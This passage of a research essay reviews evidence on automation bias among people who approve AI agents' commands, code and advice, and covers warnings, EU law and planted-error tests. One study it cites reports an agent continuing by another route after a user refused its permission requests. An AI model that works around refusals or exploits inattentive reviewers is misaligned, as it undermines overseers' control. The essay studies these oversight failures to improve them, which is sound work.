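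The result fits habituation, or the practised response of pressing "approve", better than it fits a mental set in the strict sense, which would be a practised method of checking. Someone with a mental set examines the output but neglects the part that matters. A permission prompt often contains just one short command, so there is little to neglect. The dangerous command also presumably looked unlike the routine ones before it, although the box around it was the same. A tester who missed an obviously dangerous command had therefore probably stopped reading. Anthropic recorded what testers decided but not what they read, so the data cannot confirm this.

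The 13.6% also may not apply to other reviewers, because the testers had no code or customers of their own to protect and could reasonably have assumed that damage in a test environment didn't matter. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose, but they may also be more absorbed in the work that the prompt interrupts.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study while making auto mode the default. The main count is hard to dispute, because a tester either approved the command or did not. There is more room for interpretation in the choice of commands and the decision to report only two points in the session. I think the low catch rate is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands under these conditions, but the decline is only suggestive.

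### Approvals in ordinary use

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic considers the 97% a sign that many users click reflexively, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone cannot show how many approvals are reflexive.

The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no to Claude, but not that they check plans more carefully than commands. A user may reject a sound plan only because they prefer another approach, whereas a command that lists the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with.

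Prompts and plans also give people very different amounts of practice in approving. If rejections fall at random and p is the approval rate, then

average number of approvals between rejections = p / (1 − p)

People approve about 32 permission prompts for each one they reject (0.97/0.03), but only about 1.6 plans (0.61/0.39). Permission prompts therefore produce runs of approvals several times as long as Luchins's series of five set problems, while plans hardly produce runs at all. The difference in rejection rates is consistent with long runs making people less critical, but also with plans giving people more reasons to object.

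Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect how risky their work was.

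Many users have stopped reviewing most commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered general-purpose programming tools such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without a prompt. No one reviewed the harmful action when it happened in those cases, so a mental set could not have hidden the fault. Users may still have turned the prompts off because they were tired of them.

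In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. An attentive user who has never approved a command before could make the same mistake.

An experiment with approval prompts supports this explanation. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the actions were unsafe. Many of the unsafe ones looked harmless by themselves. In one scenario, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contained raw invoice data that the user had said must not leave.

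Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions (55%). Those who also saw the exact command details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 39 of 120 (32.5%). Approval of safe actions fell much less, from 91.7% to 87.5%. In the signal detection model described earlier, unsafe actions looked about 1.3 standard deviations more suspicious than safe ones with the short prompt, and about 1.6 with the extra information. The extra information therefore made people better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, as well as more inclined to refuse.

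Half of the actions were unsafe, so long runs of correct approvals were rare. Even so, the volunteers caught only 45% of the unsafe actions when the prompt left out the evidence, though that was far more than Anthropic's testers caught. The frequency of unsafe actions may partly explain the difference, but the volunteers also had only to judge requests, while the testers were in the middle of a coding task.

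Reviewers may approve AI work for reasons that have little to do with whether they notice a fault. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. One interviewee refused several permission requests, but the agent continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still operating within the limit. After such an experience, a reviewer may conclude that refusing is not worth the effort.

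### Varying what people see first

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to testing the effect of an earlier run, because they controlled it. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports, but that the researchers had written themselves. Each person saw ten tables and judged whether the value suggested for each was correct.

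The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four of them faulty, in random order. If seeing three correct suggestions had made people more likely to approve later ones, the first group should have missed more of the four faulty suggestions.

The researchers found no meaningful difference in overall accuracy, missed faults or wrong rejections. The experiment was large enough to detect quite small effects. In another comparison, also between two halves of the sample, it found a difference of two percentage points in accuracy (68% against 66%, p = 0.028).

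This counts against the idea that a few good outputs quickly make people careless, but it is weaker evidence about long runs of good outputs. Crooks and McNeil's students seldom failed the extinction problem unless they had practiced for a long time, and Beck and colleagues' participants had only three tables to form a habit. Faults were also common after those tables, so anyone who caught the first one or two had a reason to keep checking.

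The comparison is also limited because participants in the second group could be influenced by three wrong suggestions only if they recognised them as wrong, and some faults were hard to recognise. People caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those in which the value came from the wrong year or category. Accuracy fell to 31% when finding the fault required understanding the reporting rules, so lack of knowledge was evidently a bigger obstacle than inattention for many reviewers.

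Participants sped up, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables to 48 seconds on each of the rest. This could reflect practice or declining care. The first three tables were also always the same three, so they may have taken longer to read. People spent almost exactly as long on faulty suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so there is no sign that faults made them pause.

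The two-point difference came from requiring half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they called a suggestion wrong. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more faults but also made fewer wrong rejections. Their accuracy was slightly higher overall, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The lower rejection rate fits the prediction that people approve more when rejecting takes more effort, an effect that doesn't depend on a run of earlier approvals.

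People's general attitudes mattered more than anything the researchers varied. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer faults than those who liked it, even though the task had objective answers. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no reliable difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, that the bonus was too small, or that it seemed out of reach.

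*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes another experiment that varied people's early experience, by changing how many AI errors they saw and whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks. It used participants' bids to measure how much they wanted the AI's help, but people can want that help and still check the AI's work closely.

None of these experiments isolates a mental set. Anthropic's testers had approved different numbers of commands in a row, but the company doesn't report comparing faults that looked like the earlier commands with faults that didn't. Beck and colleagues assigned the earlier run of suggestions at random. They varied whether those suggestions were correct, but not how closely they resembled the later ones.

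### Months of code review

A habit may not form within a few sessions or screens, so records of real work over several months are a useful complement. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Their data cover 11,429 reviews over 207 days in 2025.

The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half, a small but statistically clear change (standardised difference 0.25). About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

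Across 10,104 comments, the researchers found no steady decline in variety of vocabulary, references to specific pieces of code, or requests for specific changes. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. If reviewers had stopped examining the code, we might expect their comments to have become shorter and vaguer.

These measures could miss a decline because they cover only written comments, and reviewers sometimes approve code without commenting. The researchers also used a language model to compare the meaning of the comments. Each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than a random split of the same comments would produce. This might reflect a change in how people reviewed, but it might equally reflect a change in the code they were discussing, since projects move between topics.

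Approvals may also have risen because the AI agents improved during those months, reviewers learned which changes they could trust, or teams got better at giving the agents instructions. Yu and colleagues had no independent record of which changes were faulty, so they could not calculate the share of faulty changes that reviewers caught.

Their reviewers also did not work under the conditions most likely to produce a mental set. At an approval rate of 36.6%, the formula for runs gives an average of only 0.6 approvals before the next review that does not approve. Such reviewers are reminded that the AI's code may need work far more often than a user who approves 97% of permission prompts.

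### Accepting a proposed fix

Controlled experiments can show whether a reviewer accepts bad code, because the researchers know which code is bad. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) gave 385 participants code changes to review and a proposed revision to accept or reject. They varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether the revision was labeled as the work of a human or an AI system.

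Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, a statistically significant difference. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label and no clear evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

The experiment therefore doesn't support automation bias as an explanation, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the labels had no effect. Complexity is a simpler explanation for many false acceptances. A reviewer who can't easily work out what the code does may accept the proposed fix because rejecting it would require a reason. The experiment did not test a run of approvals, so it doesn't show whether complexity and habit make each other worse.

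Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, observed 14 students and professional developers in more natural conditions. The participants worked for an hour on their own or open-source projects while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a large language model, and labelled actions that seemed to reflect one of 15 groups of cognitive bias. They also noted reversals, meaning actions the developer later undid, redid or discarded.

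| Bias group | Actions involving a language model | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 76 | 33 (43.4%) |
| Instant gratification | 156 | 46 (29.5%) |
| Familiarity preference | 89 | 25 (28.1%) |
| All actions involving a model | 808 | 238 (29.5%) |

The researchers write that fixation led to the largest number of reversed actions, but their counts show that instant gratification, the preference for a quick result despite later problems, led to more. Fixation had the largest share of its actions reversed.

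Fixation here means holding to an initial assumption despite new or contradictory evidence. One developer copied file-reading code from ChatGPT and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept duplicating the same code until she realised the file path was wrong. Subjects in the jar experiments similarly tried variations of the old method on an extinction problem. But the developer's assumption came from a single attempt rather than a run of successes, and she knew something had gone wrong.

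The group that the researchers call familiarity preference is closer to a mental set, because it covers people who favour a familiar approach even when it works less well. Actions in this group were reversed slightly less often than the average for all actions involving a model. One developer asked ChatGPT to convert some settings into Python because he knew Python better. This added nearly two minutes to a simple task, but he never reversed the decision. The harm from a mental set may not show up in a count of reversals, because the person never notices a better way.

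The same problem affects false acceptances, because developers can reverse a bad decision only after they discover it, and a fault they miss leaves no reversal. The study had 14 participants, and its labels depend on how the researchers interpreted each action, so it is best taken as a description of how fixation can look in practice. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often fixation causes reviewers to approve faulty work.

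### Experts in their own field

Most participants in these experiments were doing a task that someone else had set. The evidence does not consistently show that experts judging familiar material resist bad AI output better, although the strongest chess players did resist the familiar mate.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data or make decisions. Many of the studies found automation bias, while others found little or none. Results also varied among studies of experts in the relevant field, even when the AI had the same role of suggesting one answer for the person to accept or reject.

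Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that differences between tasks and users explain many of the contradictions. They criticise researchers for describing tasks in too little detail, removing them from their normal context and testing too few of the people who would use the system. Their survey gives good reason not to assume that crowdworkers' mistakes will carry over to professionals, but it doesn't show that professionals are safe when they work on material from their own field, since studies of experts also have conflicting results.

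The expert raters in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those two points from the right rating, 41% of those three points away and 55% of the largest, which were four points away. Small errors may matter less in such ratings, but a small error in a medical dose or an account number can be serious.

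The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows in more detail how experts combine AI advice with their own judgement. The participants, nearly all practising pathologists, judged the same 20 images with and without the AI. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. Of the 560 estimates made with AI advice, 67 moved across the threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases account for the 7% rate of automation bias.

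This rate could understate or overstate automation bias. The 560 estimates include many where automation bias could not have occurred, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among the remaining cases must be higher. But experts sometimes give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, even without advice. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

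The AI's advice also made people more accurate on average. Without a countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when people worked alone to 11.7 with advice. With a countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. A reviewer who ignored the AI to avoid automation bias would have missed this improvement.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by modelling the final estimates as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's suggestion. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's suggestion 0.44, so the experts relied on the AI almost as much as on their own judgement.

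Time pressure shifted the balance:

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's suggestion | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The countdown did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. With only 19 cases in each column, that difference is uncertain. The experiment does not show whether reliance grew over a long run of good advice, because about half of the AI's predictions were highly accurate and the rest had substantial errors.

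More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. This implies a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups, compared with an average reliance of 0.51. The chess experiments found a similar pattern, in which greater skill reduced fixation but, at most skill levels, did not eliminate it. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years of experience, so the estimate is unreliable for beginners.

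## Warnings given to people who oversee AI

People who review AI output receive several kinds of warning. Chatbots often show a fixed line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Some systems prompt the user to verify each answer, and some employers run courses on automation bias. Other systems mark words or answers for which the model's confidence is low.

| Warning | General or specific | When it appears |
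|---|---|---|
| Notice that the AI can make mistakes | General | Constantly |
| Instruction to check carefully | General | Once in the guidance, or constantly beside each answer |
| Training on automation bias | General | Once, or at long intervals |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | Specific | Only where the model's uncertainty is high |
| Message that the AI is withholding advice | Specific | Only when the advice might do harm |

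A notice beside every answer cannot show which answer is faulty, so it lacks the hint that Luchins's pupils got from the timing of "Don't be blind". A specific alert can help if it appears more often on faulty outputs than on sound ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and that an alert appears on 80% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer sees 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so

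P(faulty | alert) = 16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

The alert raises the chance of a fault from 2% to 14%, which makes a careful check more worthwhile, but six out of seven alerts are still false. Four faulty outputs carry no alert, and a reviewer who has come to rely on alerts may not examine them.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to help the people who oversee them stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include those used in education, asylum decisions or criminal proceedings. The requirement doesn't normally apply when a programmer approves an ordinary code change.

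Point 4(b) of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides a system to supply it in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

Awareness is one of five abilities on the list. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This safeguard doesn't depend on awareness, and it has some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

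As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law (Annex I). Systems on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

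The same regulation softened a separate duty on training. Providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

### Whether a duty of awareness can work

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, the provision is the first in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to put a notice in the instructions. They also object that awareness is too narrow a goal. A lighter workload could make overseers less prone to automation bias without making them more aware of it, and the deployer, not the provider, controls the workload.

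The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, so a court would probably have to infer its absence from biased decisions, and a single decision rarely shows bias. Suppose an attentive overseer catches 80% of a certain kind of fault and an overseer with automation bias catches 50%. The biased overseer is only 2.5 times as likely to miss a given fault (0.5/0.2). Ten misses in twenty faulty outputs would be about 87 times as likely from the biased overseer, but a legal case may concern only one decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check the timestamps of an overseer's decisions for signs of inattention.

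In some cases nobody can be certain that the output was faulty. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider wants each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the list fails the provider's test. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. An overseer who approves the list may therefore have exercised judgement or merely accepted the system's output.

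There is still a good case for the rule because it addresses a well-documented problem, and its flexible wording allows measures that suit different systems while the science is unsettled. A single compulsory measure could miss important features of a workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which they read to mean that a provider fails to meet the standard if it never assesses whether its awareness measures work.

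They suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. The most demanding standard would require an experimental test of each oversight arrangement, though they doubt that legislators would impose that burden on every high-risk system.

Another possible defence is that the law deliberately tolerates some human error so that people still make the decisions. An overseer who wrongly rejects a machine's advice has at least made the decision. But Laux and Ruschemeier warn that such overcorrection can also harm the person the advice concerns.

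### Tests of notices and highlighting

Because overcorrection is possible, a fair test of a warning has to count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A simple measure of how well people tell good advice from bad is

discrimination = share of wrong advice rejected − share of right advice rejected

If a warning makes people reject ten percentage points more of both the AI's correct and incorrect advice, the difference between the two rejection rates stays the same. People then trust the AI less but are no better at telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

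*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both errors in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. For one group, it ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For another, uncertain words were highlighted in red or pink. The results cover cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

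| Condition | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 14 points |

The disclaimer seems to have made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice further, but it also led people to reject more right advice. The evidence for the disclaimer is modest, because neither change was clearly significant by itself. A combined measure was significant (p = .04), but it was one of many comparisons.

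The disclaimer's advantage also largely disappeared in a second task, in which people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. If we count advice as accepted only when people adopted the AI's estimate almost completely, the disclaimer cut acceptance of unhelpful advice from 32% to 21%. Acceptance of helpful advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, although that drop could be due to chance. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, therefore rose only from 15 to 18 points. With highlighting, it fell to 7 points, mainly because far fewer people accepted helpful advice.

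Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, which makes extra suspicion look less harmful than it would be with a reliable system. If the logic-question figures for highlighting held for 1,000 outputs, 2% of them faulty, reviewers would catch about 4 more of the 20 faulty outputs but wrongly reject about 137 more of the 980 sound ones. Reviewers who haven't worked out an answer beforehand might respond differently, since answering first itself prompts people to think.

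Highlighting may have worked poorly because it marks uncertainty about words. Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if the model had given it a log probability below −1, which means less than about a 37% chance of coming next. A model can be unsure which of two synonyms to use but right about the facts, or nearly certain of every word in a false sentence. The researchers did not tell participants how they had chosen the red words. Highlighting also made people spend longer on the advice and find it less helpful.

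A shorter warning had no detectable effect in a trial with 186 medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked the students to choose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases. They then showed the students an argument for the other diagnosis, which they attributed to ChatGPT. The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

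This result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also gave the AI's advice an average weight of only 0.15, about half the usual figure for advice in earlier experiments, so the warning had little trust to reduce. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial can't show whether the warning improved judgement.

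A notice might even make an AI system seem more trustworthy. Todkar (2026) conducted an exploratory survey of 52 people for *The Transparency Trap* and found that some took disclaimers as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. The disclaimer's position and prominence did not significantly change how much influence people said it had. But these self-reports are hard to trust, since people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

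### Cues that depend on the answer

A cue can help reviewers be more selective if it differs between good and bad answers. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested several features of AI answers with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. Sources and contradictions give a reader something to check, whereas a fluent explanation may only make the answer more convincing. But a visible contradiction helps only with faulty answers that contain one.

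A system can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025) tested whether clinicians who are told that an AI has withheld its answer decide as they would have without the AI, as designers have often assumed. Withholding advice partly offset the loss of accuracy caused by inaccurate AI advice. But when clinicians learned that the AI was abstaining, they missed more conditions that needed treatment, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before.

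The message changed the kind of mistake clinicians made, possibly because some took the absence of a finding as a sign that nothing was wrong. An overall accuracy figure would not show this change, which matters because a missed condition can be much more serious than an unnecessary treatment.

People also respond differently to the same policy of withholding advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser always gave advice to one group and sometimes abstained with the other. The researchers told the second group that the adviser was selective, but they chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice equal, so any difference between the groups came from how people reacted to the policy.

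Selective advice made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get. It tended to have the opposite effect on people who considered themselves less expert. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

Among the self-described experts, acceptance fell over repeated decisions even though the advice was always appropriate, and abstention slowed the decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental burden of comparing the advice with one's own view. Repetition therefore does not always make people more accepting. Someone with their own view may tire of the advice and ignore it, while a reviewer who only has to press "approve" may tire and accept everything.

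### Being told about failures and meeting them

Bad advice can still mislead people who have been trained, even though training gives them more time to absorb a warning than a line on the screen does. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained serious, deliberate errors for one of the two groups. The group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

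The classic study comparing warnings about failures with direct experience of them comes from industrial automation. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They told one group that the aid could fail and exposed the other to wrong diagnoses during training.

People who had experienced failures during training later checked more of the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. But the training did not reliably reduce commission errors, in which an operator acts on a wrong recommendation. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Operators could also check more and still overlook the reading that would reveal the fault, as would be expected if they had a mental set.

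The better checking is consistent with Neroni and Crilly's finding that seeing one's own fixation helped but a lecture did not. As in their study, the benefit may not fully carry over to a different kind of failure.

The timing of failures may matter too. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nourani and others in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A training course that starts with the system's successes could weaken its own warning. But Beck and colleagues also cite evidence that people become averse to algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperform people. Trainers should therefore include sound outputs as well as faulty ones and count how many of each the trainees reject.

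Simply prompting people to adjust their trust may not be enough. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested such a prompt in a quasi-experiment (a study without full random assignment) with physicians who used an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses. The prompt did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy, although the researchers considered the work preliminary and called for larger studies.

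### How repeated warnings fade

People can get used to a permanent notice and stop paying attention to it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer might lose its effect in long-term use. Each of their participants saw it at most four times, and the students in Kıyak and colleagues' experiment worked through only three cases, so neither experiment shows what happens after hundreds of answers.

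In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues repeatedly showed people computer security warnings while recording their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later viewings. It dropped much less when the warning looked different each time.

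In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues found that people's attention to repeated warnings declined over a five-day working week but partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance varied.

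The field experiment matters more for reviewers because it measured what people did. Recognising something familiar takes less effort, so a weaker brain response to a familiar picture need not mean that a person will ignore its message. Unlike security warnings, a line of small print under a chatbot's answer doesn't interrupt the user or require a response, so it may lose its effect even faster. None of the AI experiments described here ran long enough to test this.

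Specific alerts can also lose their effect, especially when most of them are false. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a reviewer would see about six false alerts for every correct one and might reasonably learn to dismiss alerts. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical decision support in which large numbers of recommendations caused alert fatigue and substantially reduced acceptance. A designer could raise the threshold to show fewer alerts, but more faulty outputs would then go unflagged.

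Changing a warning's appearance may reduce reviewers' habituation to it but would not break a mental set in how they check the output.

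## Review tasks that do not depend on habitual approval

Reviewers can approve by habit only if the task allows it, and designers can change the task in several ways that interrupt different parts of the habit. Most of the evidence comes from related work such as baggage screening, flight simulation and medical diagnosis. Few studies follow people who review AI output over several weeks.

### Planted errors

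Luchins's extinction problem gave practised subjects a case in which their method failed. A planted error can do the same for reviewers if they find out when they have missed it. It interrupts the expectation that the next output will be sound, and it lets the catch rate be measured, which is hard to do from ordinary work when faults are rare. Luchins's freshmen went back to the long method after the extinction problem, so one interruption is not enough and planted errors must be repeated.

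*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many airports now use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the system planted one.

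Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, where 728 screeners viewed about 1.2 million planted items. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted items had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

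Planted items therefore help an airport tell better screeners from worse ones, but they are a poorer guide to how many real threats get through. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the planted ones. Their scores on planted items also rose over the four years, either because they became more skilled or because they came to recognize the images. The data do not show which.

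Some planted images also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% unrealistic, because the item sat oddly among the luggage or because no attacker would put it there. They judged 65% unrealistic when the item was among loose belongings in a tray, and 8% when it was inside a bag. Screeners may start looking for signs that an image was planted instead of for weapons, and reviewers of AI work could likewise learn what planted errors usually look like.

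Both airport studies covered only screeners who work with planted images, so they cannot show how much planting improves detection.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the activity of a company's AI agents and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment included only one dangerous command per session, so it could not show whether repeated planting keeps people alert. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch flaws, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

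Real AI faults may also be harder to see than planted ones because of how AI is trained. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that training on human feedback favours output that looks correct to human judges. The faults that survive this training may be the ones people struggle to notice, while planted errors are limited to those someone has thought of. Reusing faults from past AI output would be more realistic, but would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody eventually found.

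Test designers can also easily leave out a whole class of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Seven of the errors went undetected by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made up only of false statements would not have revealed this weakness.

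Planting errors creates problems besides the extra reviewing. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the system must withdraw it before it takes effect. Reviewers may also blame the AI for errors it did not make. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people first saw an AI system make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks, and those who saw more errors were willing to pay less for its help. Telling reviewers immediately that an error was planted should limit this misplaced blame. However, Buser and colleagues note that a baggage screener who is told that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

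### What a 60% catch rate says

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 real outputs a day, one of them faulty, and the system adds 10 outputs with planted errors. After five days, the reviewer has caught 30 of the 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, and its approximate 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 46% to 74%

This is good evidence that the reviewer misses many errors of the planted kind under these conditions. Without planted errors, there would have been only five real faults that week, too few for a useful estimate.

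If real faults were as easy to catch as the planted ones, the reviewer would let about two of the five through. But the calculation cannot show that they are. If s is the share of real faults that resemble the planted errors, and u is the catch rate for all other faults, then

catch rate for real faults = s × 0.60 + (1 − s) × u

With s = 0.6, the answer could be anywhere from 36%, if the reviewer catches none of the other faults, to 76%, if the reviewer catches them all. Planting more errors of the same kind would narrow the first interval but not this range. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, make the same point about planted errors and recommend choosing types that match the errors an organisation most needs to catch.

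The 60% also applies only while planting continues. Planting raises the share of faulty outputs from 0.5% to about 5% (11 of 210), and the experiments on rare targets suggest that people would miss a larger proportion of faulty outputs if that share fell again.

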